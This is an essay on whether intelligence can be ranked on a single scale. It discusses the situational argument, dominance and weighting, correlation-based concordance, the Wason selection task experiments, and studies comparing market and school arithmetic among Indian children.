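# Whether intelligence can be ranked on a single scale when its traits depend on the situation

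## The argument and what a ranking requires

Intelligence is a loose name for the mental capacities that people, other animals and, on many accounts, machines use to learn, solve problems and reach goals. People often treat it as a quantity. Teachers call one pupil more intelligent than another, zoologists compare apes with crows, and companies present each new AI model as smarter than the last. Psychologists have put numbers on such comparisons since 1905, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their test in France. The modern intelligence quotient (IQ) is a score on a set of mental tests, scaled so that the average is 100. Anyone who ranks minds in this way assumes that they can be placed on a single scale.

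Ranking intelligence on a single scale assumes that "more intelligent" has a fixed meaning, whether or not the scale uses numbers. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between classificatory concepts (intelligent or not), comparative concepts ("more intelligent") and quantitative concepts (an IQ of 130). Assigning numbers always produces an order, but that order may not match anything in the things measured. Critics of ranking deny that "more intelligent" has a fixed meaning for a number to capture.

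One argument against ranking intelligence on a single scale, the situational argument, starts from the origins of mental capacities. Here, a trait is a lasting mental capacity, such as spatial memory or planning, and a scenario is a task together with the setting in which an agent meets it. The argument has four steps.

1. Traits evolved, or agents learned them, to meet particular challenges. (An empirical claim.)
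2. Scenarios call for different traits. One trait may be enough for intelligent behaviour in one scenario, while another scenario needs several traits together. (Also empirical.)
3. Therefore the order of agents, from best to worst, changes with the scenario. (Empirical too, and it needs evidence of its own.)
4. Therefore no single order of agents by intelligence is correct. (Conceptual: it depends on what "intelligence" and "correct" mean.)

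The psychologist Robert Sternberg has worked out a detailed version of this argument for human beings. The writer Kevin Kelly applied similar reasoning to machines, and the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel later did the same in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). The AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun have used such reasoning to question whether human intelligence is general at all.

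### From the origin of traits to a change of order

The best-known defence of the claim about origins comes from evolutionary psychology, which explains mental mechanisms as products of natural selection. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) begin with the engineering principle that one machine rarely solves two different problems equally well, which is why people own both screwdrivers and saws. They expect the same of brains. The circuits people use to pick nutritious food by taste and smell, for example, would be a poor guide to choosing a mate. A specialised circuit works well because it has what they call a crib sheet, built-in information about one kind of problem. People use a crib sheet about beliefs and desires to predict one another's behaviour, but it misleads them when they apply it to lifeless objects.

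Learning can adapt a mind to its challenges within one lifetime. In *Adaptive Intelligence*, Sternberg (2021) cites studies of London taxi drivers whose heavy use of navigation skills led to growth of grey matter in the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory.

Scenarios also differ in how many traits they draw on. Cosmides and Tooby list seven jobs that specialised circuits must do for you to see your mother walk, even though it feels like a single act. The jobs include analysing shape, detecting motion, judging distance and recognising her face. Further circuits check these results against one another.

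Even if the premise about origins is entirely true, a broad ability could still exist on top of the narrow ones. *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, a later chapter by Cosmides and Tooby (2002), distinguishes dedicated intelligence, the ability to solve a fixed set of target problems, from improvisational intelligence, the ability to improvise solutions to new ones. Their examples of dedicated problem-solving include the desert ant, which wanders far for food over ground with few landmarks, then walks straight home because it has kept a running sum of its movements. They hold that humans have both kinds of intelligence. They find improvisation hard to explain and suggest that it arises when many specialised programs work together inside a system that regulates how temporary, local information affects the rest.

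Their theory even allows one mind to outrank another. The more dedicated intelligences a system has, the broader the range of problems it could solve. A mind with every specialised circuit another has, plus a few more, should do at least as well in every situation, unless the extra circuits interfere with the others.

This theory also does not, by itself, support any claim about ranking people. The circuits that Cosmides and Tooby describe help to explain why a human and a dung fly react differently to the same smell, but they develop in all normal human beings, so they don't distinguish one person from another. To bear on how two people rank, the situational argument needs the added premise that shared traits work better in some people than in others, or that people have learned different things. Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* reports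 that when someone at a 2006 conference asked Tooby what he made of general intelligence, he replied "To heck if I know!"

The third step requires both varied scenarios and agents whose profiles cross. An agent's profile is its set of scores in the separate scenarios, and two profiles cross when each agent outscores the other in at least one scenario. If one person has the better memory, plans better and reads other people better, she will come first in every scenario, however much the required mix of these abilities varies. Crossing profiles do seem to exist. According to Cosmides and Tooby's account of the research of their time, an autistic child with a normal IQ may be unable to draw simple inferences about what other people believe, while children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, struggle with very simple spatial tasks but infer mental states well. If that account is right,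 swapping a spatial task for a social one reverses their ranking.

Even if the mind has separate mechanisms for different tasks, we cannot infer from this how often profiles cross. The heart and the liver do different jobs, but bad food or illness can weaken both, and people with sound hearts may well tend to have sound livers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* describes the mind, on this theory, as a collection of independent, task-specific mechanisms. That independence concerns how the mechanisms work, so only test scores can show whether people who do well at one task also tend to do well at another.

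### From a change of order to "no correct order"

Sternberg argues that intelligence exists in the interaction between a person, a task and a situation, rather than in the person, and that no single number will capture how people handle different ranges of situations. He says conventional tests sample a fairly small range of tasks and an even narrower range of situations, usually a timed test in a room where the score has consequences. As an example, he imagines people who sensibly protected themselves against COVID-19 but then handled a personal conflict or their job badly.

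Yet he also borrows an idea from personality research that makes ranking possible again. In Whole Trait Theory, a trait is a distribution of momentary states, so an intelligent person is someone who acts intelligently more often, across many situations. Two people can differ in that frequency, though the difference depends on which situations are counted.

Definitions of intelligence will not decide the question. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy. Cyril Burt defined intelligence as a general capacity that enters into everything a child says, does or thinks. Someone who accepts his definition will take a change in rank order between situations as a sign that something besides intelligence affected the result. Anne Anastasi defined it as a composite of the functions a person needs to survive and advance within a particular culture, which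 comes close to assuming the situational argument's conclusion. Legg and Hutter concede that one definition can hardly be called objectively correct. Their own, the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", leaves open which environments to include and how much each should count. Those two choices largely determine any ranking, as a small example shows.

### Orders, dominance and weights

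An ordering of agents is total if, for any two of them, one ranks above the other or they are level, and partial if this is true of only some pairs.

Three hypothetical agents each have a score out of ten for memory and another for planning. Scenario 1 is a recall task in which only memory counts. Scenario 2 is a delivery round in which the agent must remember the addresses and plan a route between them. The weaker trait limits performance in Scenario 2, so an agent's score there is the lower of its memory and planning scores.

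| Agent | Memory | Planning | Recall (scenario 1) | Delivery round (scenario 2) | Sum, equal weights | Sum, delivery round doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

A leads in recall, B leads on the delivery round, and C comes last in both. One agent dominates another when it does at least as well in every scenario considered and better in at least one. So A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other. The scores alone therefore yield a partial order, which places C below A and B but doesn't rank A and B relative to each other.

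An open pair is not a tie. If A and B were tied, any improvement in A would put A ahead. But if A's memory rose from 9 to 10, B would still win the delivery round by 5 to 2, so A would still not be ahead.

To turn these scores into a total order, someone has to decide how much weight each scenario gets, then add the weighted scores into one number. With equal weights, A beats B by 11 to 10, but if the delivery round counts twice, B beats A by 15 to 13. B takes the lead once the delivery round counts for more than four-thirds as much as recall. C ranks last under any positive weights.

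Equal weights are as much a choice as any others. If an examiner had marked the delivery round out of twenty and recall out of ten, adding the marks would have doubled the weight of the delivery round without anyone deciding that it should. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that overall scores in general are arbitrary, because for any model of the weights there is another, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. That seems right about A and B, but it is wrong about C, whose place is the same under every model that uses these two scenarios and gives both positive weight.

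C's rank depends on which scenarios are on the list. C has less memory and less planning than either rival, so it can't beat them in a scenario where only those two traits matter and more of a trait does no harm. But another scenario might depend on a third trait at which C excels, such as recognising faces. Having more of a trait might also do harm, as a crib sheet does when someone applies it to the wrong kind of problem. Any scenario added to the list could be an exception, so a claim of dominance is established only for the scenarios already on it.

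Chen discusses a proposal to add up results over all environments, which would avoid having to choose a list of them. Chen objects that nobody can list every combination of task and environment, let alone test an agent in each, so some bias towards the tested environments will remain. It is also not always clear where one scenario ends and the next begins. Chen imagines two students learning the same material. Student A learns fast at first and slows down after mastering 90% of it. Student B starts slowly but at the 90% mark learns faster than A. Which student is the more efficient learner depends on when the teacher measures their progress.

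### What a correlation does for a ranking

A single reversal rules out dominance, but it is little evidence about a whole population. In the example, two of the three pairs keep the same order in both scenarios, and a ranking that held for two-thirds of pairs would often be useful. The useful quantity to measure is the concordance rate, which is the probability that, for two randomly drawn agents, the one ahead on one measure is also ahead on the other.

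Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, connected this chance with the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). If the two sets of scores jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

concordance rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula follows from geometry. Two randomly drawn agents keep their order if the differences between them on the two measures have the same sign. After rescaling, this pair of differences can be drawn as an arrow on a plane, equally likely to point in any direction. Each measure divides the plane into a half where one agent leads and a half where the other does, and the angle between the two dividing lines is arccos(r). The measures disagree only when the arrow falls into one of the two wedges with that angle, which happens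 with probability arccos(r)/π, so they agree with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π.

At r = 0 the rate is 50%, the same as chance. At r = 0.3 it is about 60%, at 0.7 about 75%, and at 0.9 about 86%. Even a correlation of 0.9, which is very high for a psychological measure, leaves about one pair in seven in the opposite order. Chen cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.43 between intelligence tests and tests of complex problem-solving, which corresponds to a rate of about 64%.

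The average hides a large difference between close pairs and distant ones. If r = 0.7, an agent who leads another by a fifth of a standard deviation on one measure has about a 56% chance of leading on the other, while an agent who leads by two standard deviations has about a 92% chance. A ranking can therefore be almost worthless for ordering agents with similar scores and still reliably separate those near the top from those near the bottom.

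Correlation also makes the choice of weights matter less, though the choice remains arbitrary. Suppose two scenarios have scores with the same spread, and one judge weights them equally while another gives the second twice the weight. If the scores are uncorrelated, the judges rank about one pair in ten differently. At r = 0.7, they rank fewer than one pair in twenty differently.

Negative correlations have the opposite effect. Sternberg reports that in rural Kenya, scores on tests of adaptive intelligence correlated negatively with IQ scores. By adaptive intelligence he means the ability to cope with the tasks and situations in a person's actual life; one test question was about which local herbal medicine treats a sick child. Under the same normal model, a child who scored higher than another on one of these tests would more likely than not score lower on the other.

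However, a correlation found in one population may not hold in another. Chen points out that researchers have built AI systems specifically to solve IQ-test problems, and that we can't assume test scores go along with other abilities in machines as they do in people. A concordance rate of 75% among schoolchildren therefore doesn't apply to a comparison between a schoolchild and a computer program.

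### Three things a ranking can claim

People who call a ranking of minds meaningful may be making any of three claims, and a good objection to one may not refute the other two.

The most demanding claim is that one agent dominates another, meaning that it does at least as well in every scenario. This claim requires no weights or statistics, and a single genuine reversal refutes it for that pair. The situational argument is strongest here because, if two agents' profiles cross, no ranking of them holds in every scenario, however their scores are averaged.

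A more modest claim is that one number predicts performance across scenarios. Chen's test of this claim is that if a definition of intelligence ranks one subject above another in testing, that subject should also be likely to do better in similar real-world settings, other things being equal. Because the subject need only be likely to do better, the claim can hold even if the order reverses in a minority of settings. Sternberg, who holds that no single number is enough, accepts a good part of this claim. He writes that general intelligence correlates with many real-world outcomes, and he attributes this to an analytical component that most real-world problems share. Two people's scores may therefore help predict how they will do in untested scenarios, even if their order changes from one scenario to another.

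The last claim is that one number serves a stated purpose. A courier firm that faces two delivery rounds for every recall task has a reason to count the delivery round double and hire B. An archive that needs only recall should hire A. The weights come from the work, so each employer can choose without finding out who is more intelligent. The claim can still fail if the number doesn't suit the purpose. A firm that a single botched delivery would ruin should compare the lowest score in each profile instead of the sums.

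Each case below, from a logic puzzle to scales that include both machines and people, therefore requires three separate judgements: whether any agent dominates another, how well one score predicts the rest, and what purpose a single number would serve.

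## One logic puzzle in several settings: the Wason selection task

Experimenters can change a reasoning puzzle's setting without changing its logic, which lets them test how much the setting alone matters. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the most famous such puzzle, the selection task, in 1966.

Four cards lie on a table, showing A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether any of them breaks the rule?

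The answer is A and 7. A card breaks the rule only if it has an A but no 3, so you have to check the number behind the A and the letter behind the 7. The D card can't break the rule because it has no A, and the 3 can't because any letter on its back fits the rule. Most people pick A alone, or A and 3. Only 10–20% pick A and 7, according to Scientific American.

For every rule of the form "if P, then Q", the solution is to turn over the card showing P and the card showing not-Q. The table compares the letters-and-numbers version with two everyday rules from *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content* (Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2011). One is a social contract, which obliges people to give something up or meet a requirement in return for a benefit, and the other is a safety precaution.

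| Version | Rule | P (turn over) | Not-P | Q | Not-Q (turn over) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | If a card has an A, it has a 3 | A | D | 3 | 7 |
| Social contract | If you borrow my motorcycle, you have to wash it | Borrowed it | Didn't borrow it | Washed it | Didn't wash it |
| Precaution | If you surf in cold water, you have to wear a wetsuit | Cold water | Warm water | Wetsuit | No wetsuit |

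The three rows are logically identical, yet more than 75% of people solve a realistic version, according to Scientific American.

### Cassava root and tattoos

In the 1980s most researchers attributed this difference to familiarity. They reasoned that people who have often seen a rule broken can use those memories to work out which cards to check. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, tested this explanation against the hypothesis that people have mental procedures specialised for social exchange. Cosmides and Tooby (2015) define social exchange as an interaction in which one party provides a benefit on condition that the other provides one in return.

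Her prediction came from evolutionary biology. Someone who traded favours but could not spot cheats would give favours without getting any back, so natural selection should favour people who look for anyone who takes a benefit without giving what they owe in return. They should do this even when the rule is unfamiliar.

She ran four experiments, each with 24 Harvard undergraduates. Every student solved four puzzles: a social contract from a fictitious culture, a descriptive rule from a fictitious culture, a familiar rule about transport, and an abstract rule. One of the fictitious rules allowed a man to eat cassava root only if he had a facial tattoo. In one story, cassava root was a rationed privilege that required the tattoo. In another, tattooed men lived in a different place from other men, and perhaps everyone ate whatever was most available. In the first experiment, the rule was worded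 the same way in both stories, so only the story could account for a difference in success.

Experiments 3 and 4 reversed the social contract to read, "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." A cheat is still a man who eats the root without a tattoo, but the cards that could expose him are now not-P (no tattoo) and Q (eats cassava root). The logically correct cards, P and not-Q, show a man who has met the requirement and a man who has gone without the benefit, and neither can have cheated. Someone reasoning logically would therefore choose different cards from someone looking for cheats.

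| Share of students choosing each answer | Exp. 1 (law) | Exp. 2 (private deal) | Exp. 3 (law, reversed) | Exp. 4 (private deal, reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social contract: cards that expose cheats | 75% | 71% | 67% | 75% |
| Social contract: logically correct cards | 75% | 71% | 4% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar descriptive rule: logically correct cards | 21% | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| Abstract rule: logically correct cards | 25% | 29% | 12% | 33% |
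| Familiar transport rule: logically correct cards | 46% | 38% | 50% | 58% |

Familiarity cannot explain these results, because students did about as well with the strange social contracts as a similar group of Harvard students did with the familiar rule that beer drinkers must be over a minimum age (78%). Better logic cannot explain them either, because almost nobody gave the logical answer on the reversed contracts. Cosmides concluded that natural selection has equipped people with rules of inference specific to social exchange.

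Cosmides, Clark Barrett and Tooby later tried to narrow down what prompts people to look for cheats. In 2010 they reported that people search well for violations when the violator would gain, would be acting on purpose and could easily get away with it, and less well when one of these conditions is missing. In other experiments, Cosmides, Tooby and Laurence Fiddick extended the theory to physical danger, for which they proposed a separate specialised mechanism.

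### Learned schemas and relevance

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak offered an explanation that needs no mechanism specific to cheating. They held that people learn general schemas from repeated experience, including one for permission. The permission schema has four rules, two of which matter here: if you take the action, you must have satisfied the precondition, and if you haven't satisfied the precondition, you must not take the action. Anyone who applies these two rules will turn over P and not-Q.

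In the 1985 experiments, as Cosmides reports them, 85–90% of participants solved puzzles about postage and immigration forms when the text gave a reason for the rule, and 55–60% did when it gave none. The experiments also included an abstract permission rule, which allowed "action A" only after "precondition P" was satisfied. The success rate for this rule was 61%, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers.

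Cosmides replied that the added reasons had turned the postal and immigration rules into social contracts. In the postal rule, the post office was charging extra for the privilege of sealing a letter. She argued that even the rule without content implied that someone wanted to do A and had to earn it. She pointed to permission rules with no obvious benefit, such as one that anyone wearing blue must be over 20. Only 25% of participants solved the puzzle with that rule when it came before the drinking-age puzzle. Far more did when it came afterwards and they could treat blue clothes as another privilege of age. A general permission schema has difficulty explaining that result. The result is much weaker evidence about where the cheat-detecting procedure comes from, and Cosmides grants that her experiments did not test whether it is innate or learned.

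Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that the cards people pick reflect how they understand the rule, rather than a special kind of reasoning about it. On their account, listeners work out what would make a statement worth saying, then check the cards that bear on that. A story about cheats works because it leads people to look for someone who has taken a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Other stories should work too, if they draw attention to the combination that breaks the rule. In one of their puzzles, a politician claims that everyone of working age has a job. A person of working age without a job would refute him, and people already think of that case as unemployment. Many more people solved this puzzle than solve the abstract one, although it involves no exchange, permission or danger.

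This makes high success rates weaker evidence of a mechanism for catching cheats. The results for the reversed contracts are harder to dismiss, but a supporter of the relevance account can say that students understood the reversed rule as "only tattooed men may eat cassava root" and picked the right cards for that rule. Cosmides agrees that people read an unstated "may" into such rules, though she attributes this to the specialised procedure. The selection task alone may not settle who is right, because every answer depends on both how a person understands the rule and how they reason about it.

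The situational argument does not depend on whether Cosmides or her critics are right, because its first premise is that traits either evolved or were learned. The experiments support part of its second premise, since the same person may fail or succeed at the same logical problem depending on its setting. They do not yet show that a change of setting changes how people rank against one another.

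### A change of level and a change of order

A scenario can make a task easier for everyone without changing who is ahead. Suppose a story about cheats raises one student's score from two correct answers in ten to seven, and another's from four to nine. Both students do much better, but the second still scores higher.

One simple way to see this is to treat a person's score in a setting as a sum of three parts:

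score = ease of the setting + general ability of the person + fit between this person and this setting.

When we subtract one person's score from another's in the same setting, the ease of the setting cancels out. The two people can swap ranks between settings only if differences in how well each person fits each setting outweigh their difference in general ability. Cosmides's success rates are averages over 24 students, so they estimate how easy each setting is and contain almost no information about fit. Every student could keep the same rank even with a gap of 50 percentage points between the success rates for a social contract and an abstract rule.

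Girotto and Katya Tentori (2008), as summarised by Kaufman and colleagues, found that everyone in their sample who solved the abstract puzzle also solved the social contract version, as did 28% of those who failed the abstract one. Each participant therefore solved both puzzles, only the social contract, or neither. More participants solved the social contract, but nobody did better than another participant on one puzzle and worse on the other, so these two puzzles rank the sample on a single scale with many ties. Two puzzles are a very coarse measure, though, and a longer test could still show reversals.

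### Does general intelligence help only with new problems?

In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), the evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that general intelligence evolved as one more specialised mechanism, for solving problems that our ancestors rarely met, such as a bush fire started by lightning or the worst drought in a century. He predicted that people with more of it would do better on new problems but no better on ancient ones, such as detecting cheats, finding mates or getting along with relatives. If he is right, a ranking by general intelligence would not predict who is better at the ancient tasks, and its concordance rate with a ranking by skill at those tasks would be 50%.

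Kanazawa contrasts this with Cosmides and Tooby's idea that improvisational intelligence is built from many specialised programs. He takes their view to imply that people with high IQs should also be better at catching cheats.

Kanazawa's evidence from the selection task comes from Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who compared the scores of students who solved it and students who failed it on the SAT, an American university admissions test. On the abstract version, those who solved it averaged 1,270 and those who failed averaged 1,187, a gap of 0.82 standard deviations. The gap was 0.35 standard deviations for one social version and 0.09 for another, which was too small to be statistically significant. Kanazawa himself calls the experimental evidence equivocal. Kaufman and colleagues list three earlier studies that disagree with each other. Compared with abstract rules, realistic rules showed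 a weaker link with ability in one study, a stronger link in another, and a similar link in the third.

Kanazawa also cites a large American survey in which scores on a ten-word vocabulary test correlated at 0.53 with years of schooling but at practically zero with ever having married. This comparison is weak evidence about ability, because marriage also reflects what people want, and he concedes that very bright people may not want to marry.

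Kaufman and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving a computerised selection task to 112 pupils aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge, England. The pupils saw 70 cards one at a time and had four seconds to judge each. Twenty-five cards came from arbitrary rules (such as "If the soda is diet, then it has to be in a purple container"), 20 from precautions and 25 from social exchanges. The researchers estimated g, a statistical summary of what scores on many mental tests share, from six measures covering abstract, verbal and spatial reasoning, associative learning, working memory and processing speed.

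As Cosmides would expect, pupils were more accurate and faster on precautions and social exchanges than on arbitrary rules. But g correlated with accuracy on all three, at 0.25 for arbitrary rules, 0.36 for precautions and 0.44 for social exchanges. Under the normal model, these correlations correspond to concordance rates of about 58%, 62% and 65%, though the formula is only approximate here because accuracy on the familiar problems was above 85%, close to the maximum.

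Kanazawa's hypothesis requires correlations near zero for precautions and social exchanges, but these were higher than the correlation for arbitrary rules. Kaufman and colleagues attribute the lower figure for arbitrary rules mostly to measurement error, since those items gave the least consistent scores. Correcting for that error raises the three correlations to about 0.36, 0.44 and 0.51, so it explains only part of the gap. With or without the correction, the pattern goes against Kanazawa's hypothesis and fits the prediction he attributes to Cosmides and Tooby.

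The study included no purely abstract puzzles, so it cannot show whether g matters even more for those. The time limit may also have favoured pupils with high g, although controlling for processing speed made little difference. The narrow range of ability at a selective college probably lowered the correlations.

Accuracy on one type of problem also predicted accuracy on the others. Scores on precautions and social exchanges correlated at 0.63, a concordance rate of about 72%. Scores on arbitrary rules correlated at 0.42 with social exchanges and 0.28 with precautions, for concordance rates of about 64% and 59%. After correction for measurement error, the three correlations rise to 0.90, 0.71 and 0.49. Pupils therefore rank similarly on the two familiar kinds of problem, but less similarly on either of these and arbitrary rules. Some reversals in rank are probably real, but many of those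 in the raw scores come from measurement error.

### When the marking scheme changes the order

In Kaufman and colleagues' test, the logical answer was always the one that exposed rule-breakers. In Cosmides's reversed contracts, the two answers differ, so a person's rank can depend on which one is scored as correct. In her third experiment, only one of the 24 students gave the logical answer to the reversed contract, and that student was also one of only two to give it on all three other puzzles.

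If answers are marked by logic, the student got all four puzzles right, doing at least as well as the other 23 on every puzzle and better on the reversed contract, which they all missed. If answers are marked by whether the chosen cards would expose a cheat, the student fails the reversed contract and 16 others pass it. At most one of those 16 had also solved the other three puzzles, so the student and at least 15 classmates each pass a puzzle that the other fails. The instructions asked students to look for violations of the rule, which could mean departures from its wording or cheating on the deal it describes.

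## Market arithmetic and school arithmetic

Changing the setting should change how people rank most easily when they have practised for different settings. Arithmetic is a good test of this because the same sum can come up at a market stall or in a school exercise, and some children practise mostly in one of those places. In 2025 the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and four colleagues published a study in *Nature* that compared Indian children who work in retail markets with schoolchildren who do not.

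### One sale, worked two ways

The researchers began with 201 children working in markets in Kolkata. According to MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work vs. school*, a researcher posing as a shopper asked for the price of 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram, then the price of 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The shopper then asked for the total, handed over a 200-rupee note and collected the change.

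A textbook would write the same problem as 200 − (0.8 × 20 + 1.4 × 15). The answer is 163 both at the market and in school, but people can reach it in more than one way.

| Step | One way to do it in your head | The school method on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Potatoes | A kilo costs 20. Taking off 200 grams saves 4, which leaves 16. | 8 × 20 = 160; restore the decimal point: 16.0 |
| Onions | A kilo costs 15. Another 400 grams costs 6, which makes 21. | 14 × 15 = 210; restore the decimal point: 21.0 |
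| Total | 16 and 21 make 37. | Add in columns: 37 |
| Change | 3 more makes 40, 60 more makes 100, and 100 more makes 200: 163. | Subtract in columns, borrowing from the hundreds: 163 |

The middle column is only an illustration, and the market children may have used other shortcuts. MIT News reports that they seemed to be good at rounding, which turns 43 × 11 into 43 × 10 plus another 43. Duflo said round numbers made no difference to the school children, who had a better grasp of written division and subtraction. Banerjee thought the school children struggled in market conditions because they had "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it". If he and Duflo are right, market sales and written exercises require different skills even when the numbers are the same.

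### Each group leads in its own setting

After the sales, the researchers gave the Kolkata children a standard national maths test. They found the same contrast among 400 market children in Delhi. They also tested 200 pupils who did not work in markets, from 17 Delhi schools, partly in a make-believe market. In a final comparison, they gave problems of both kinds to more than 200 Delhi children, some from markets and some from schools.

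| Task | Market children | School children |
|---|---|---|
| Kolkata: real sale, by the second try | 95–98% | – |
| Kolkata: divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number | 32% | – |
| Kolkata: two subtractions with two-digit numbers | 54% | – |
| Delhi schools: typical problems, with paper and unlimited time | – | 96% |
| Delhi schools: make-believe market, with paper and unlimited time | – | 60% |
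| Final comparison: market problem, no paper, limited time | 85% | 10% |
| Final comparison: division and subtraction, with paper | 45% | 59% |
| Final comparison: word problem about buying two vegetables, no aids | About a third | Under 1% |

The Kolkata results on their own could be a change of level, like the results of Cosmides's card puzzles. The final comparison, which includes both groups on both kinds of task, shows a change of order. The market children lead by 75 percentage points on the market problem, and the school children lead by 14 points on written division and subtraction.

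We can also infer something about individual children from these group averages. Since 85% of the market children solved the market problem and 55% failed the written ones, at least 40% did both. By the same reasoning, at least 49% of the school children failed the market problem and solved the written ones. If we draw one child at random from each group, the chance is about 20% to 32% that only the market child solves the market problem and only the school child solves the written ones. In nearly all the other pairs, the children do equally well on both tasks, or one does better on at least one task and no worse on the other.

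Adding the scores would hide the reversal. With equal weights, the market children lead 130 to 69, and the school children would lead only if the written problems counted more than five times as much. But that margin depends on which problems the researchers chose. Harder written problems might have widened the school children's lead on that test, and an easier market problem might have narrowed the market children's lead at the stall.

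### Memory, help and effort

A remembered price would have given a child only part of the answer, because the shoppers bought two goods in unequal amounts and then needed change. A child who sells potatoes every day might remember what 800 grams cost, but would still have had to work out the rest.

Another trader might have helped the market children with a real sale, but such help can't explain how about a third of them solved the word problem without any aid. They did much worse on the word problem than on the market problem in the same comparison. This could mean that the word problem was harder or that a realistic sale made the arithmetic easier for them.

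Motivation is harder to rule out from these figures. A seller who hands back too much change loses money, while a child who makes a mistake on a researcher's test loses nothing. Low effort on tests might explain why the market children did better at work than on the national test, but it doesn't explain why they beat the school children so clearly on a word problem about an imaginary purchase.

The market and written tasks differed in several ways. In the final comparison, children had a time limit and no paper for the market problem, but had paper for division and subtraction. The school children's 10% success rate on the market problem may therefore be due as much to the missing paper as to the market setting. In the make-believe market, where pupils had paper and unlimited time, 60% succeeded, but these were different pupils solving different problems, so the difference between the two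 rates doesn't measure the effect of paper.

### What different practice leaves open

The researchers compared groups with different experience but did not assign children to markets or schools at random. Children who are bad at sums may give up market work or never start it. The researchers also wanted to learn how pupils who do well in school handle market problems, so the 200 pupils' 96% may be higher than a typical pupil would score.

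Many of the market children still attended school, and others had stayed until seventh or eighth grade. Yet in the larger Delhi sample, only about 15% of those in school had reached average proficiency in maths. The gap between their market and school arithmetic is more surprising because they had spent years in classrooms while doing harder sums at work. We can't attribute their weak written results to intelligence without first asking how well they had been taught.

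The researchers also did not measure how fast either group would learn the other's task, so the published results don't show whether one group would learn both kinds of arithmetic faster. Someone would have to train both groups in both kinds and compare their progress. If the same group improved faster on both, a person who thinks of intelligence as the ability to learn would rank that group higher, whatever its starting scores. If each group improved faster on a different task, the ranking by learning speed would also reverse from one task to the other.

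The results also don't show how the children rank within each group. The market child who is best at mental arithmetic may also be the best in that group at written division. In that case, a single arithmetic score would rank children well within each group but badly across the two groups. A supporter of g can accept everything in the table, because nobody expects general ability to replace practice. The results do count against the simpler idea that arithmetic is one skill that a child either has or lacks and can use anywhere.

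### Street vendors in Brazil and herbal medicine in Kenya

Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann had found part of this pattern in Recife, Brazil, in 1985. They bought goods from five young street vendors, who got almost every sum right. When the researchers later gave them the same problems as a formal test, the vendors' average fell to 74%. Adults show similar drops. Dairy workers who made no mistakes when loading orders in a warehouse averaged 64% on a formal arithmetic test. Unlike the Indian study, the Brazilian one had no comparison group of children who did not sell things, so it shows that vendors' scores changed with the setting but can't show whether the ranking of vendors and other children would reverse.

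*The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001) reports on the herbal-medicine study mentioned earlier. The 85 children in the study were aged 12 to 15 and all came from one village in western Kenya, where most children have parasitic infections at any given time. Sternberg and his colleagues tested what the children knew about the herbal medicines that villagers use against illness. The correlations between these scores and measures of academic intelligence and achievement were either trivial or significantly negative, even after the researchers allowed for family income and status.

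With 85 children, a negative correlation must reach about −0.21 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Under the normal model, that corresponds to a concordance rate of about 43%. A correlation that only just reached significance would have a plausible range of roughly zero to −0.4. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong positive link in that village, but the sample is too small to show whether the negative link was slight or substantial.

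Sternberg suggests that villagers may think time spent on academic skills takes away from practical ones, and vice versa. In later accounts he adds that families took the children they thought intelligent out of school early, because those children could be useful in other ways. This second explanation is compatible with a general ability to learn. If quick learners leave school and study herbs while slower learners stay in class, the two kinds of knowledge will correlate negatively even though the same ability helps with both. The correlation could change if the village divided its children's time differently.

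Sternberg regards intelligence as adaptation to an environment, which includes changing the environment or leaving it for a better one. He holds that the basic mental processes, such as defining a problem and choosing a strategy, are the same everywhere, but people who apply them well in one context may not do so in another. Tests of practical and academic intelligence can therefore correlate positively, negatively or not at all.

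The psychologist Linda Gottfredson rejects the wider theory. In *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003), a review of an earlier book by Sternberg and his colleagues, she argues that the book's main empirical claims rest largely on selective reporting, and that its theory is plausible only if readers ignore much contrary evidence. She considers practical intelligence to be knowledge of particular tasks that people learn to cope with a particular environment. That seems a fair description of knowing which herb treats which illness.

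Sternberg could answer that the test measures an ability to acquire such knowledge, with herbs as the local example. But an ability to learn whatever a place requires should appear in many places, which makes it look like general intelligence. Riot IQ, a company that sells IQ tests, makes this objection on its website. It also attributes poor practical skills in highly intelligent people to imperfect correlations, motivation and personality. The company has an interest in the answer, but the objection is a good one. A second general ability isn't needed to explain the Kenyan results, though they do show that a test of school learning can be a poor guide to who knows how to treat malaria.

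### Ranking a person or a person in a setting

Someone might conclude from the Indian results that we have been ranking the wrong things. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and argues that it belongs to an "agent-in-context", an agent together with the relevant parts of its surroundings.

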